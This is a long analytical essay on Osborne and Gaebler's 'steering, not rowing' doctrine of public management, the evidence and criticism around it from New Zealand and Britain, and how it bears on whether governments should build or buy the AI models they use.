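# Osborne and Gaebler's "steering, not rowing" and government capacity in AI

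## What Osborne and Gaebler meant by steering and rowing

In *Reinventing Government* (1992), David Osborne and Ted Gaebler argued that governments should concentrate on steering and let other organisations row wherever they do it better. Steering means setting goals, making policy, allotting money and writing rules. Rowing means doing the work that carries those decisions out, such as teaching a class, collecting rubbish or inspecting a factory.

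Osborne was a writer and political consultant, and Gaebler was a former city manager. Their book spent weeks on The Washington Post's best-seller list, according to Reason (July 1992), and Bill Clinton, then running for president, was among its admirers. The timing helped the book's reception. In an interview Stephen Eide published as *Reinventing Government at 20* (2015), Osborne recalled that it appeared at the tail end of a recession, when the federal deficit was about $290 billion and politicians were desperate for ideas.

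Osborne and Gaebler complained in the book that American public agencies were rule-bound monopolies. Governments had built them in the industrial era to deliver standardised services to mass markets, and Osborne told Eide that the model had worked very well in its day. By the 1990s, he and Gaebler thought, such bureaucracies had become "bloated, wasteful, ineffective", a phrase quoted in Education Week's *'Entrepreneurial Spirit' Is the Key To Reviving Schools, Book Argues* (1992). In a passage reproduced in *Ten Principles of Reinvention*, they wrote that reformers had designed public agencies to keep politicians and officials from misusing public money or gathering too much power, but had ended up controlling every input while ignoring results. Monopoly made this worse, because an agency with no competitor lost neither revenue nor customers when it performed badly.

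Osborne and Gaebler called their remedy "entrepreneurial government", meaning government that uses competition, measures results and gives its managers freedom. Steering was the first of its ten principles. The other nine are that governments should empower communities, encourage competition, follow missions more than rules, fund outcomes, serve customers, earn money as well as spend it, prevent problems, decentralise authority and work through markets.

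### The metaphor and the first chapter

E. S. Savas, a management professor at the City University of New York and an advocate of privatisation, used the steering and rowing metaphor before Osborne and Gaebler did. He pointed out that the word "government" comes from a Greek word meaning to steer. "The job of government is to steer, not to row the boat," he wrote, adding that delivering services is rowing and that governments are not very good at it. Patricia Collins, who chaired the University of Maine System's trustees, quoted him in *To steer or to row* (1993), the record of a conference panel on privatisation. She also cited Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York, as saying that government must see that services are provided but need not provide them.

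Savas was making a judgement about competence, while Cuomo was making a point about responsibility that holds however well or badly public employees work. Osborne and Gaebler took Savas's image but were closer to Cuomo's view. The successes on their book's jacket include public employees who rowed well, in city sanitation departments that had halved their costs and were beating private firms in head-to-head competition.

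Their first chapter, "Catalytic Government: Steering Rather Than Rowing", is mainly an argument about power. Whoever steers a boat, they wrote, has "far more power over its destination" than whoever rows it. Osborne (2007), in a paper also titled *Reinventing Government* and written for a United Nations forum in Vienna, observed that policy makers who rely on their own employees for every service are captives of a monopoly supplier, so they can adopt only the policies that those employees are able and willing to carry out. Policy makers who can choose among many suppliers, he argued, make more policy decisions, set more institutions in motion and in some cases regulate more.

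To show how wide the choice was, Osborne and Gaebler drew up a chart of 36 alternatives to delivery by public employees, including contracting with a private firm. The chart starts with familiar instruments such as regulation, taxes, grants and loans, moves on to vouchers and partnerships between governments, and ends with methods they called avant-garde, such as seed money and restructuring a market.

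That proportion matters because many people read the book as a case for privatisation. Osborne has always denied this. He reminded Eide that the introduction contains the sentence "privatization is not the answer", and he called privatisation "just a tool". He and Gaebler did favour competition over monopoly almost everywhere, at least in services. Osborne also warned that contracting goes wrong when a firm bids low, waits until the government has lost the ability to do the job itself, and then raises its price. He advised keeping some public capacity and making it compete with the private bidders.

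### Uncoupling, and what people confuse with it

The later books define steering and rowing more exactly than the famous *Reinventing Government*. Osborne and Peter Plastrik published *Banishing Bureaucracy* in 1997. On the page that introduces its online edition, *Banishing Bureaucracy & The Reinventor's Fieldbook MERGED*, they rank it above *Reinventing Government*, which they say drew only a rough map. *The 5 C's*, a summary of the scheme on the same website, defines steering as policy and direction, and rowing as operations. In Osborne's fuller 2007 wording, steering covers policy and regulatory functions, while rowing covers service delivery and compliance, meaning checking that people obey the rules and acting when they do not.

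Uncoupling is the organisational step that follows, in which a government puts functions with fundamentally different purposes into different organisations so that each can pursue one or two clear aims. It separates steering from rowing, one kind of service from another, and service work from compliance work. The resulting organisations may all be public, as when New Zealand split its transport department into a small policy ministry and five operating bodies. Osborne and Plastrik (1997), in *Aligning the Strategies*, add that separation does far more good if the rowing organisations also get control over their own resources and incentives to perform.

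Osborne describes uncoupling steering from rowing as virtually identical to the "federal decentralization" that the management writer Peter Drucker had long recommended to large corporations. The comparison holds for companies, where head office sets direction and the divisions run themselves. For government, Drucker proposed something narrower in a passage that appears in *The Daily Drucker*, a systematic policy of using nongovernmental institutions for the actual "doing". Osborne and Gaebler do not require that nongovernmental institutions do the rowing.

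Job training shows how these arrangements differ in practice. Osborne and Plastrik (1997), in *Creating Clarity of Purpose*, use it to distinguish outputs from outcomes. The training is the output, and skilled people who find and hold jobs are the outcome. Suppose a state labour department runs training centres for people out of work, and its own employees teach the courses. The state could reorganise this in several ways.

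| Arrangement | Who decides the goal | Who does the training |
|---|---|---|
| Single department (the starting point) | The department's leadership | The department's own employees |
| Uncoupling | A small policy office, which sets a target for people in lasting work | A separate public agency with a performance agreement, or any other provider the office chooses |
| Contracting out | The department, which stays responsible for the service | A firm or charity with a contract |
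| Purchaser/provider split | Whoever decided it before | The agency's own centres or outside bidders, from which a purchasing unit in the agency buys courses |
| Privatisation by sale | The new owner of the centres | The new owner's staff, for customers who pay |
| Smaller government | Nobody, because the state ends the programme | Whoever the unemployed can find and afford |

The purchaser/provider split comes closest to uncoupling, but Osborne and Plastrik call it "similar to but not identical with" the separation of steering and rowing, because an agency can buy without steering. A purchasing unit told to obtain 10,000 course places is still rowing, however well it runs the tender and writes the contract. The steering is done by someone else, who asks whether wage subsidies or childcare would put more people into work than course places. British agencies split buying from providing through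 what the government called market testing, in which public units competed with outside bidders for their own work.

Contracting out has the same limit, because it changes who rows without improving the steering. If the labour department hires a firm and pays it by the classroom hour, the department still doesn't know whether anyone finds a job.

Brookings' *Foundations of Reform* (2005) distinguishes governments that privatised by selling public enterprises from those that relied on contracts with nongovernmental partners. Selling goes further because the buyer then decides what the service is for, a decision that a contracting government keeps. After a sale, the government can influence the service only through regulation or subsidy.

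Steering does not mean smaller government. Osborne and Gaebler wrote in their preface, "We believe deeply in government," and libertarians took this seriously. The Cato Institute's *Reinventing Government*, a reply to Osborne from the mid-1990s, describes the chapter on steering as a plan to enlarge government's role in society and opposes it for that reason. City Journal's *Is Reinventing Government Enough* makes a related complaint, that the trouble with government was too many mandates, not inept administration. Both critics saw that a government can cut employees while extending its reach, which friendlier readers often missed. Osborne and Gaebler's account of power implies that a government should expect to do both.

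### Where regulation falls

Regulation is harder to classify than job training, because an inspector exercises state authority but spends the day on operations. In 2007, Osborne classed some regulatory work as steering and some as rowing. In road safety, for example, a legislature that sets the legal alcohol limit for drivers is steering, while a police officer who stops a car and administers the breath test is rowing, just as the instructor at the training centre is.

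Regulation counts as steering only if "regulation" means writing the rules. Most bodies called regulators write rules and also enforce them, so on Osborne's terms a single agency often both steers and rows. An advocate of uncoupling steering from rowing would want to split such an agency.

Osborne has been less consistent about who may do compliance work. In 2007 he wrote that managed competition, in which public agencies and private businesses bid against each other for contracts, suits any service or compliance function. His one reservation was that only public bodies should bid for work that people don't trust private firms to do because it involves safety, national security, privacy or due process. He told Eide nearly the opposite, saying that competition beats monopoly in services, but that "you do need a monopoly" in regulation and in compliance functions like police work.

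The two statements can be reconciled if the competition is for the right to hold a monopoly. For example, a town might take bids from two neighbouring police forces and give the winner sole authority for five years. This is a charitable reading, and the interview offers little support for it. Either way, compliance counts as rowing in the 2007 paper whoever performs it, and calling a task rowing does not settle whether a private firm should do it.

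Osborne and Plastrik also concede that the separation "is rarely pure". Compliance organisations have to interpret the laws they enforce. An officer who lets every driver just over the speed limit go has in effect raised the limit on that road. When service organisations' budgets shrink, they must choose which policy goals to protect and which to neglect, often without instructions. Managers also frequently draft the goals and strategies that elected officials then approve. Osborne and Plastrik still assign steering mainly to elected officials and their senior appointees, whom they call "policrats". Their definitions are therefore more useful for establishing who should have the final say on a decision, and answer for it, than for identifying which decisions count as policy. They would quickly fail if used to classify every official act as either steering or rowing.

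### New Public Management and Gore's review

The doctrine belongs to a wider movement that was under way before the book appeared. The political scientist Christopher Hood gave that movement its standard definition in a 1991 article, "A Public Management for All Seasons?". New Public Management was his shorthand for a set of broadly similar doctrines that had dominated administrative reform in many rich countries since the late 1970s. He listed seven:

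- hands-on management by professionals
- explicit standards and measures of performance
- control through outputs
- the break-up of large departments into separately managed units
- competition within the public sector
- private-sector styles of management
- discipline in the use of resources

Much of *Reinventing Government* fits Hood's list. Both include competition and payment for results, and Hood's break-up of departments resembles Osborne and Gaebler's uncoupling of steering from rowing. Greenwood and Mills describe Osborne and Gaebler as influential in the early advocacy of New Public Management, and *Managing the Complexity of Outcomes* cites them with Vice President Al Gore for the view that public bodies, lacking market signals, should borrow the results-based rewards of private firms. But six of Hood's seven doctrines concern how to run the rowing, and the seventh, the break-up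 of departments, can serve that purpose alone. Osborne and Gaebler add a claim about government's proper role, which they make in chapter 1.

Less of that claim carried over into federal reform. In March 1993 President Clinton asked Gore to lead a six-month study of the federal government, the National Performance Review, which drew much of its inspiration from the book. Osborne advised Gore, according to the publisher's page for the 1993 paperback of *Reinventing Government*. The review's report, *From Red Tape to Results*, came out that September with four chapters, on cutting red tape, putting customers first, empowering employees and cutting back to basics. These themes come mostly from the principles about missions, customers and decentralised authority. The report also tied reinvention to a smaller workforce by proposing to eliminate 252,000 federal jobs. The argument for steering is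 compatible with such cuts but does not require them.

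## The case for separating direction from delivery, and the objections to it

Osborne and Gaebler argued mostly by example. Laid out as an argument, their case has five premises:

1. Governments can separate policy from delivery.
2. Providers will compete for the work.
3. Government can specify what it wants and check that it got it.
4. A government that no longer delivers a service still knows enough to steer it.
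5. Steering is government's job, and government can do it well.

The case for contracting out depends on all five premises, but the case for splitting up departments while keeping all the work in public agencies doesn't depend on the one about competition.

### Separating policy from delivery

The case for separation is clearest where one body has conflicting duties. Osborne and Plastrik report that until 1987 New Zealand's state coal agency owned most of the country's coal mines and also licensed its private competitors. Even someone with no particular faith in markets could want to split those duties between two bodies.

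Critics reply that most government work doesn't divide so neatly. In a long attack on *Reinventing Government* in the liberal magazine The American Prospect in 1994, the reviewers insisted that "there is no way to separate government from politics, operations from substance".

British experience gives the objections some support. From 1988 Britain moved operational work into executive agencies, semi-autonomous bodies that were supposed to run services while their parent departments kept control of policy. By January 1998 there were 138 of them, employing 77 per cent of the civil service. In *Traditions and Public Sector Reform*, the political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes (1999) cites evidence that the separation broke down in both directions. In the National Health Service, policy had moved from the department to the agency. Elsewhere, chief executives put up with constant interference from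 their departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, and one remarked, "I am a civil servant and cannot say no."

The best reply is that keeping direction and delivery in a single department doesn't ensure that ministers control policy either. Geoffrey Palmer, New Zealand's deputy prime minister in the 1980s, recalled that when his government took office, ministers found they "weren't actually in control" of the old departments. If officials shape policy under any arrangement, separation might at least make it easier to see who decided what. That is a smaller claim than Osborne and Gaebler's, and the evidence from the British agencies is mixed even on this, because a department that interferes informally makes responsibility harder to trace.

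### Competition among providers

The American Prospect's reviewers objected that Osborne and Gaebler had set up a straw man by writing as though policy makers had only ever been able to use their own bureaucracies. American governments had contracted out for decades, for everything from military research to child protection. The record was poor in the largest market, weapons, where cost overruns were chronic and corruption was widespread. Despite convictions and huge fines, no major weapons contractor had gone out of business since the Second World War, and the government had bailed out some, including Lockheed. Contractors that the government cannot allow to fail have little to fear from competition. The reviewers added that in most contracting only a few firms bid.

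In *Sharing Power*, Donald Kettl (1994), a scholar of public administration, came to a similar view from case studies that included toxic-waste clean-up, federal telecommunications and nuclear weapons production. He found that government rarely buys in truly competitive markets, and that contracting out had often made inefficiency worse. The problems grew as markets became less competitive.

Safeguards can further reduce the number of bidders. City Journal's reviewer pointed out that officials have to guard against bid-rigging and against firms that quietly divide up territory, and that the resulting paperwork and slow payment drive away many of the most competent vendors, leaving the firms best at working the system as the steadiest bidders.

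Osborne and Gaebler have a good answer to part of this, because their case rests on competition, not private ownership, as City Journal's reviewer accepted. Where too few firms bid, a public unit can compete with them. A city can do this fairly cheaply by keeping some of its own rubbish crews, but a second fighter-aircraft factory would cost far more.

Competition seems to have worked in New Zealand's telephone service. According to Osborne and Plastrik, the state company raised productivity by 85 per cent and cut prices by 20 per cent within five years of losing its legal monopoly. But the company had paying customers, unlike a prison or a child-protection service, so the premise that competition improves services has to be tested one service at a time.

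### Specifying and checking the work

Even a buyer with many bidders has to specify what it is buying. *Contracting Fairness*, Kettl's (2016) testimony to a House subcommittee, describes how the federal personnel office hired a firm called US Investigative Services to check the backgrounds of people who needed security clearances. The government wanted reliable judgements about people, but part of the firm's pay depended on how many clearances it approved, which gave it a strong reason to hurry. Investigators later found that some of its employees had falsified records and that the firm had for years certified unfinished checks as complete.

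Checking is also expensive. Rhodes cites a late-1990s count of 134 bodies that audited, inspected or otherwise regulated the British public sector from within. They spent £776 million a year, and complying with their demands cost about as much again.

Even the relative cost of contracting out is hard to check. Kettl told the subcommittee that no agreed method existed for comparing the cost of public employees and contractors. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, had found federal employees cheaper in 33 of the 35 occupations it surveyed. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had found that studies of federal and private pay disagreed because they used different methods and data.

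Kettl nevertheless thinks that governments can learn to do this well. The auditor keeps a list of the federal activities most prone to waste and fraud. By Kettl's analysis, half of the 32 areas then on the list suffered from ineffective contract management. Over 25 years, 24 areas had come off the list, and stronger contract management was essential in half of those cases. This is one scholar's reading of the list, with no control group, but it suggests that governments can correct poor specification and checking.

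### New Zealand's test

New Zealand tried separation and specification together across its whole central government. The fullest account comes from Osborne and Plastrik, who are advocates and relied heavily on interviews with the reforms' designers, especially Graham Scott, the head of the Treasury.

New Zealand's Labour Party took office in 1984 during an economic crisis, and within days the country almost defaulted on its foreign debts. Labour deregulated the economy, turned state businesses into companies and began to sell them. In late 1987 it backed a Treasury plan for the departments that remained. Ministers would set policy goals and then buy specified outputs from the departments or any other supplier. Managers would decide how to produce them. Parliament put the plan into law with the State Sector Act of 1988 and the Public Finance Act of 1989.

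A small ministry and five operating bodies replaced the transport department, which had employed 4,000 people. The ministry had fewer than 50 staff, who only advised ministers on policy, while the five bodies handled work such as maritime safety, civil aviation and accident investigation. Across the government, chief executives typically negotiated annual agreements with ministers on the quantity, quality and price of their outputs. They worked on contracts of no more than five years and gained control over hiring, pay and purchasing.

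The designers expected departments to struggle to specify their outputs. Osborne and Plastrik (1997) write in *Using the Strategies* that departments had two years to develop acceptable output measures before they were freed from central controls. One department proposed a single output for a huge, complex agency, which would have left ministers with no control over it.

The National Party won the 1990 election and asked Basil Logan, a former chief executive of IBM New Zealand, to chair a review. After five months he endorsed the framework, reporting that departments had become more efficient and more accountable to ministers, and that ministers were getting better information. The new government first tried to save money by ordering departments to economise, but Scott recalled that the orders had little effect. Ministers then saved money by renegotiating the agreements to remove or reduce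 particular outputs.

Logan also reported that ministers had trouble steering. They struggled to specify objectives for chief executives and had no clear process for setting long-term goals, so they bought outputs without first agreeing what the outputs were for. A minister could order a set number of ship inspections, for example, without deciding how much safer shipping should become. Managers answered strictly for their outputs and had no incentive to look beyond them, and nobody was accountable for the government's collective interest.

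The repair took several years. Ministers tried a World Bank planning model and found it too complex. In mid-1993 they published *Path to 2010*, a 35-page statement of long-term goals, including economic growth of 3.5 per cent a year for 15 years. Officials and ministers then broke it down into some 40 "strategic result areas" for the whole government, about 200 "key result areas" for its 41 departments and ministries, and many hundreds of milestones. Testing began in early 1995. Osborne and Plastrik published their account in 1997, too early to tell whether the new system had improved decisions.

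New Zealand showed that a government can divide its departments this way and that output agreements can give ministers real control over spending. But ministers had to build steering separately, and they started late. Osborne and Plastrik also say the reforms contributed to the economic recovery of the 1990s, but Labour had deregulated industries, cut tax rates and sold state companies in the same few years, so the recovery is weak evidence for the effect of uncoupling.

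### What a government knows after it stops delivering

After the split, fewer than 50 people advised New Zealand's ministers on transport. The concern behind the idea of the "hollow state" is whether so small a group can know enough to steer. According to *The Thinning of Administrative Institutions in the Hollow State*, H. Brinton Milward, Keith Provan and a colleague introduced the term in 1993, adapting it from a private-sector idea. In *Governing the Hollow State* (2000), Milward and Provan use it to describe the state's growing reliance on third parties, often nonprofits, to deliver social services and act in its name.

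Milward's example in Government Executive's *Can Public Policy Survive Without Government?* (2015) is mental health care in parts of the United States, where the state does almost nothing except award the overall contract. Companies and nonprofits govern the system as well as deliver the care. Milward favours involving them, and has found that contracted services perform reasonably well given stability, adequate resources and a fairly centralised relationship between the government and a lead contractor. But he worries that privatisation can outpace a government's ability to control it.

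Rhodes used a similar phrase, "the hollowing out of the state", for a loss of capacity at the centre of government. *In search of the hollow crown* (Saward, 1997) sets out his argument that when agencies and contracts break government into many pieces, accountability becomes unclear and ministers lose political control. A later government that wanted to redistribute income, for example, would have trouble steering the services it needed.

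Saward was not persuaded, because the Thatcher and Major governments had chosen these changes and had shown considerable power in pushing them through. He thought confused lines of accountability might even suit ministers by concentrating power at the centre. This is a good answer about power, but it doesn't address knowledge, since a minister can be strong enough to break up a service and still have little idea how it works.

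Kettl answers that government must be a "smart buyer" that knows what it wants, chooses good suppliers and checks what they deliver. He told Congress in 2016 that this takes skilled employees, and that the White House budget office had listed procurement among the government's most critical skill gaps. He also warned that relying too heavily on contractors for long-term missions could erode the government's capacity to support those missions.

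Steven Kelman, who ran federal procurement policy from 1993 to 1997 as part of Gore's reforms, argues in *Remaking Federal Procurement* that a government buying computers need not know how to make them, but must know how to specify the purchase, select the supplier and administer the contract. He wanted agencies to treat these skills as a core competence, since some of them contracted out most of their work. The Department of Energy spent 94 per cent of its budget on contracts, and NASA 78 per cent. He conceded, though, that the reformers of the 1990s had largely ignored contract administration, the stage at which a buyer learns whether it got what it paid for.

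Kelman is right about office computers, which a buyer can test and compare with rival models. His distinction is weaker for work such as nuclear weapons production, which hardly anyone outside the contractor may be able to judge. There, a smart buyer probably needs some people who have done the work. This is another reason, besides bargaining power, to keep some public capacity, as Osborne advises.

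Advocates of uncoupling have sometimes been careless on this point. Osborne and Plastrik say that governments usually exempt steering from competitive bidding but can bid out discrete steering functions. Their example is Arizona, which for several decades had bid out setting local mental health priorities and contracting with providers. By Osborne and Gaebler's definition, a state that does this has handed over much of the steering as well as the rowing.

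### Whether government should steer at all

The Cato Institute's speaker, replying to Osborne in person, asked why anyone should trust government with steering, the more important job. The speaker said that Osborne and Gaebler admitted government was often a clumsy rower, yet assumed with little explanation that it had "a sure hand" at the helm. The speaker gave the example of interstate trucking, where economists correctly predicted that deregulation would lower shipping rates but did not predict the far larger savings, in the tens of billions of dollars, that came when companies used flexible deliveries to hold much smaller inventories. On this view, markets discover things that no planner could have aimed for, and government steering hinders them.

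The objection weakens the argument of Savas, who thought governments were bad at rowing, more than that of Osborne and Gaebler, who blamed monopoly. They think government should steer because it is how people act collectively to solve shared problems. The trucking example doesn't refute this, because deregulating an industry is itself a decision about policy and rules that only a government could have made.

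Janet and Robert Denhardt also objected, but while Cato's speaker wanted fewer collective decisions, they wanted citizens to take a larger part in them. In *The New Public Service: Serving Rather than Steering* (2000), they argued that public servants should help citizens work out and meet their shared interests rather than try to control or steer society. In *The New Public Service Revisited* (2015), they describe this approach as norms and practices that make democracy and citizenship the basis of public administration.

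The American Prospect's reviewers had made a related complaint about treating citizens as customers. They imagined a late-night train in Chicago with few passengers, some of whom had no other way to get to work. A provider that looked only at ticket sales would cancel it. Everyone who lives in the city should have a say in whether the train keeps running, including people who never ride it.

Osborne and Gaebler's defenders can say that citizens already steer by electing the people who do, but this is harder to accept in the case of New Zealand, whose governments did most to put steering into practice. Both main parties there forced deep changes through Parliament that many voters had not agreed to, either without consulting the public or against their own campaign pledges. Stan Rodger, the minister who introduced the State Sector Act, acknowledged that he hadn't consulted on the bill. In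 1993 voters narrowly approved a proportional electoral system, which made it harder for any one party to force through such changes again.

### Three decades of reform in Britain

The best long-run evidence on reforms of this kind comes from *A Government that Worked Better and Cost Less?* (2015), by Christopher Hood, who defined New Public Management, and his Oxford colleague Ruth Dixon. The book takes its title from the Gore report and tests whether reform made British central government work better and cost less.

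Hood and Dixon measured cost by departments' administrative spending, adjusted for inflation. They measured quality by formal complaints and legal challenges, reasoning that people complain and sue more when officials handle cases carelessly or unfairly. Because departments kept changing how they recorded their figures, Hood and Dixon joined old series to new ones where they overlapped, and looked for conclusions that several imperfect sources supported. They summarised the results on LSE's British Politics and Policy blog.

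| Measure | Change over the three decades to 2010 |
|---|---|
| Running costs of civil departments | Up by about two-fifths in real terms |
| Number of civil servants | Down by a third |
| Civil service pay bill | Roughly unchanged in real terms |
| Complaints to ombudsmen | Up steeply, especially in the 1990s |
| Legal challenges | Roughly doubled between the 1980s and the 1990s; after that, immigration cases kept rising steeply and the rest were fairly stable |

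The increase in running costs came from items other than pay, such as consultancy and IT. The rise in complaints and challenges looks smaller if one counts only those that succeeded or got past the first stage. Hood and Dixon therefore concluded that, at best, government cost about the same and worked about as well as before and, at worst, it cost substantially more and worked decidedly worse.

This is a verdict on several reforms that arrived together: new management methods, new computers and new ways of presenting policy. Hood and Dixon say that they are hard to separate. There was no unreformed Britain to compare with. Costs can also rise for reasons outside government, for instance when officials have to deal with the public in more languages. The measures don't cover what services achieved, so a job-training agency that got far more people into work would score no better on them.

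One of their comparisons, between the executive agencies and central government as a whole, comes close to testing uncoupling. They found little evidence of a marked difference in performance. Osborne and Plastrik could not easily reply that separation only works alongside managerial freedom and incentives, because by their own account the British agencies had both. The comparison is rough, but it counts against the idea that uncoupling reliably brings large gains.

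The figures on IT are more relevant to contracting out. In the 1990s the Inland Revenue, Britain's income tax department, handed its entire computing operation to the data-processing firm EDS, expecting unit costs to fall by 15 to 20 per cent over the ten-year contract. Hood and Dixon found that the tax departments' administration costs rose substantially in real terms over the three decades, although nobody knows what they would have been if the department had kept its computing in-house.

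## Whether governments should build or buy the AI they use

Few writers on AI in government seem to use the slogan "steering, not rowing". The clearest link between AI and the older doctrine comes from two critics of New Public Management, the political scientists Patrick Dunleavy and Helen Margetts. In the title of a 2006 article, they and their colleagues declared New Public Management dead and named "digital era governance" as its successor. They argue that digital technology gives governments good reasons to put back together what the reformers had split up and contracted out.

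Dunleavy and Margetts (2025), in *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance*, extend the argument to AI. They point out that Britain and Australia had already set up central digital agencies that took back work from contractors. Agencies that move to the cloud also need technical staff again, even though they are renting someone else's computers, because they have to prepare their own data and software for the move and share responsibility for security. Dunleavy and Margetts also quote *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 study of US federal agencies, which found that agency technologists had built 53 per cent of the AI uses it profiled. That figure is now out of date, since it predates the chatbots and general-purpose models that companies sell today.

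They also warn that an education ministry could lose some of its ability to steer if it leaves firms to pool schools' data. A single school produces too little data for machine learning to find patterns in, so somebody has to combine the data of many schools. If the ministry doesn't do it, Google or a firm that sells software to schools will, and that firm may end up knowing more than the ministry about how pupils learn.

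Fernando Filgueiras's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2025) covers a related topic but apparently doesn't use the "steering, not rowing" slogan. The book's summary describes how AI changes the way governments produce and use knowledge, and doesn't mention steering or rowing. Its reference list includes Dunleavy and Margetts but not Osborne and Gaebler. This evidence doesn't support citing Filgueiras as an author who applies the slogan to AI.

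### What "building" covers

A government that wants a chatbot to answer tax questions can do some of the jobs involved itself and pay others to do the rest.

| Job | If the government does it | If the government buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | It gathers a vast amount of text and runs thousands of chips for weeks or months | It pays to use a company's model |
| Adapting an open model | It takes a model that anyone may download and trains it further on local languages, laws or records | It pays a firm to do the same |
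| Writing applications | Its engineers turn a model into a usable tool, such as one that summarises case files | It licenses a finished product |
| Running the computers | It keeps the model in its own data centre | It rents space in a commercial cloud |
| Evaluating the results | Its staff write tests and check the answers | It hires an evaluator or relies on the vendor's tests |

All five jobs are rowing. Steering is deciding what the chatbot is for and which of the jobs to keep.

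Training a model from scratch takes far more computing than adapting an existing one. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments on large language models (the kind behind chatbots), collects figures from published projects. Switzerland's public model, Apertus, took about 6 million chip-hours to train from scratch. Singapore's SEA-LION team made a model of the same size by adapting Llama, an open model from Meta, and used about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly one-eightieth as many. Singapore could do this only because Meta had already used several million chip-hours to train Llama.

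Governments often combine building and buying. SkillsFuture Singapore, a state agency, analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter with a model it pays to use, but keeps its records in a private database. France and Germany are working with the European firms Mistral and SAP on a system for public administration that will run in European data centres under a board of European nationals. Vietnam is building its own cloud and computing power with foreign partners such as NVIDIA and Huawei.

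Lu and colleagues define building by ownership and control, regardless of who does the work, so a government can "build" a model through a university, or even through a private firm if it has enough influence over the firm. Osborne and Gaebler would recognise this as steering. A country with a "sovereign" model may therefore have few civil servants who know how to make one.

### The seven criteria

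Lu and colleagues compare building and buying on seven criteria, most of which concern only one or two of the five jobs.

**Sovereignty** is about who controls a system that citizens and officials come to depend on. A vendor can change its prices, alter how the model behaves or suspend the service, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that even a very large customer can disagree with its supplier about terms. A model also frames answers about history, politics and national identity, which is a reason to train or adapt one locally. But owning the model removes only some of the dependence, because a state that trains on imported chips still has a foreign supplier. Lu and colleagues therefore advise governments to spread purchases across vendors of software, hardware and energy, whether they build or buy.

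**Privacy, safety and security** depend mainly on where the model runs and who can see the logs. A government can keep citizens' records under its control without training its own model. It can run an open model on its own machines or pay for a private copy of a commercial model inside an approved cloud.

The cost of building is mostly upfront, while the cost of buying grows with use. Published training costs can mislead, because they often cover only the final successful run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported about $5.6 million for its V3 model. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run, which would put DeepSeek's computing bill between $7 million and $22 million, excluding salaries and data. They suggest that a government planning to train from scratch look instead at the market value of companies that have done it,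 which is much higher.

On **economic development**, building creates research jobs and supports local universities, while buying gives local firms a strong model to base their products on. Lu and colleagues think a country that expects to keep relying on farming or mining may reasonably choose to use AI rather than build it. This criterion has more to do with industrial policy than with what a tax office needs.

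**Resources** led Switzerland to build rather than buy. The state had already paid for a supercomputer with some 11,000 advanced chips, and researchers wanted to find out whether it could train a large model. Skilled people are harder to get than chips, and the departure of one lead engineer can set a project back by months or years.

The strongest argument for adapting a model is that it can better fit a country's languages and people. Commercial models have been weak in Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The Singapore team found no good tests in some of the region's languages, so it wrote its own. It also sent people to interview farmers and migrant workers, whose lives hardly appear online. But local effort doesn't guarantee a good result. New York City spent over $600,000 on a legal chatbot that Lu and colleagues describe as internally developed, then shut it down because its advice was unreliable.

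The last criterion is **change over time**, best illustrated by SEA-LION. In 2023 the team trained two small models from scratch, partly because Meta's licence for the first Llama barred commercial use. When better open models with looser licences appeared, the team switched to adapting them, eventually at 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It cut the fourth version to 27 billion because users in the region couldn't afford to run anything bigger. Lu and colleagues conclude that a government can sensibly buy now and build later, but they warn of "capability debt", meaning that a state which never practises building finds it harder to start. They recommend small pilots to keep the option of building open.

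The framework does not weight its criteria, so two governments could agree on every entry and still choose differently. Some of its authors led SEA-LION or Apertus and have an interest in such projects. They say that where money or expertise is short, adapting an open model is often more practical than training a new one. This advice is more credible because it goes against their interest.

### A break-even calculation

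Suppose a department wants a model to summarise case files. Let F be the fixed cost of adapting an open model and putting it into service, c the cost of each summary on the department's own system, and p the price a vendor charges for each summary. For N summaries, buying costs pN and building costs F + cN. The two are equal when

N = F/(p − c)

Beyond that number building is cheaper. If the vendor's price is no higher than the department's own running cost, building never pays for itself.

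The figures below are invented for illustration. They assume a fixed cost of $3 million and 20 million summaries a year.

| Situation | Vendor's price | Own running cost | Break-even | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 cents | 2 cents | 100 million summaries | 5 years |
| Vendor cuts its price | 3 cents | 2 cents | 300 million | 15 years |
| Vendor raises its price | 8 cents | 2 cents | 50 million | 2.5 years |
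| In-house model needs more correction | 5 cents | 5 cents | Never | Never |

Five years is a long time to rely on one model, since Lu and colleagues note that the big commercial providers replace or retire theirs within months to about a year. If the department's own model were obsolete after two years, it would have spent $3.8 million on 40 million summaries that a vendor would have supplied for $2 million. Heavy use can make an in-house model cheaper, so it may be the right choice for a national tax authority but the wrong one for a small town.

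The formula leaves out lock-in. Osborne's warning about contractors who bid low and raise the price later applies here in much the same way. Once staff, software and records all depend on one vendor, the department can't build its own system overnight in response to the 8-cent price. It pays an extra $600,000 a year until it has an alternative.

The calculation also leaves out the value of what the staff learn. If the department would pay $1 million for that expertise, the effective fixed cost falls to $2 million and the break-even point to about 67 million summaries. Nobody has a good way to set that price, so an advocate of building can choose one that gives almost the result they want.

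The most important omission is probably quality. The last row of the table shows why. At $36 an hour, an official's time costs one cent a second. If the in-house model is slightly worse than the commercial one and officials spend three more seconds correcting each summary, the whole saving disappears. If a locally adapted model saved them three seconds per summary, the break-even point would halve. For ordinary office work, a government should compare the quality of the models on its own files before putting much effort into comparing computing prices.

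### The case for building

Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, make the most ambitious case for building. They define "public AI" as models that public bodies fund, provide and govern, and that the public can use. They mainly argue that building gives a state practical experience it cannot get by writing rules for others, which makes it better at regulating. They also think citizens could have a more direct say over a public model, through hearings or even votes, than over a company's.

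The claim about regulation is plausible, but they offer no example of a regulator that improved this way. Officials who have adapted and tested a model will know how easily a good test score can mislead, which would help them question a company. They would learn less about the most advanced commercial systems, which are far larger than anything most states could train. Osborne and Plastrik would also quickly notice that a state that runs its own model and regulates competing ones has the same conflict of duties as New Zealand's old coal agency. Putting the two jobs in separate bodies removes the conflict, but then the regulator gains the builders' experience only if people move between the two bodies.

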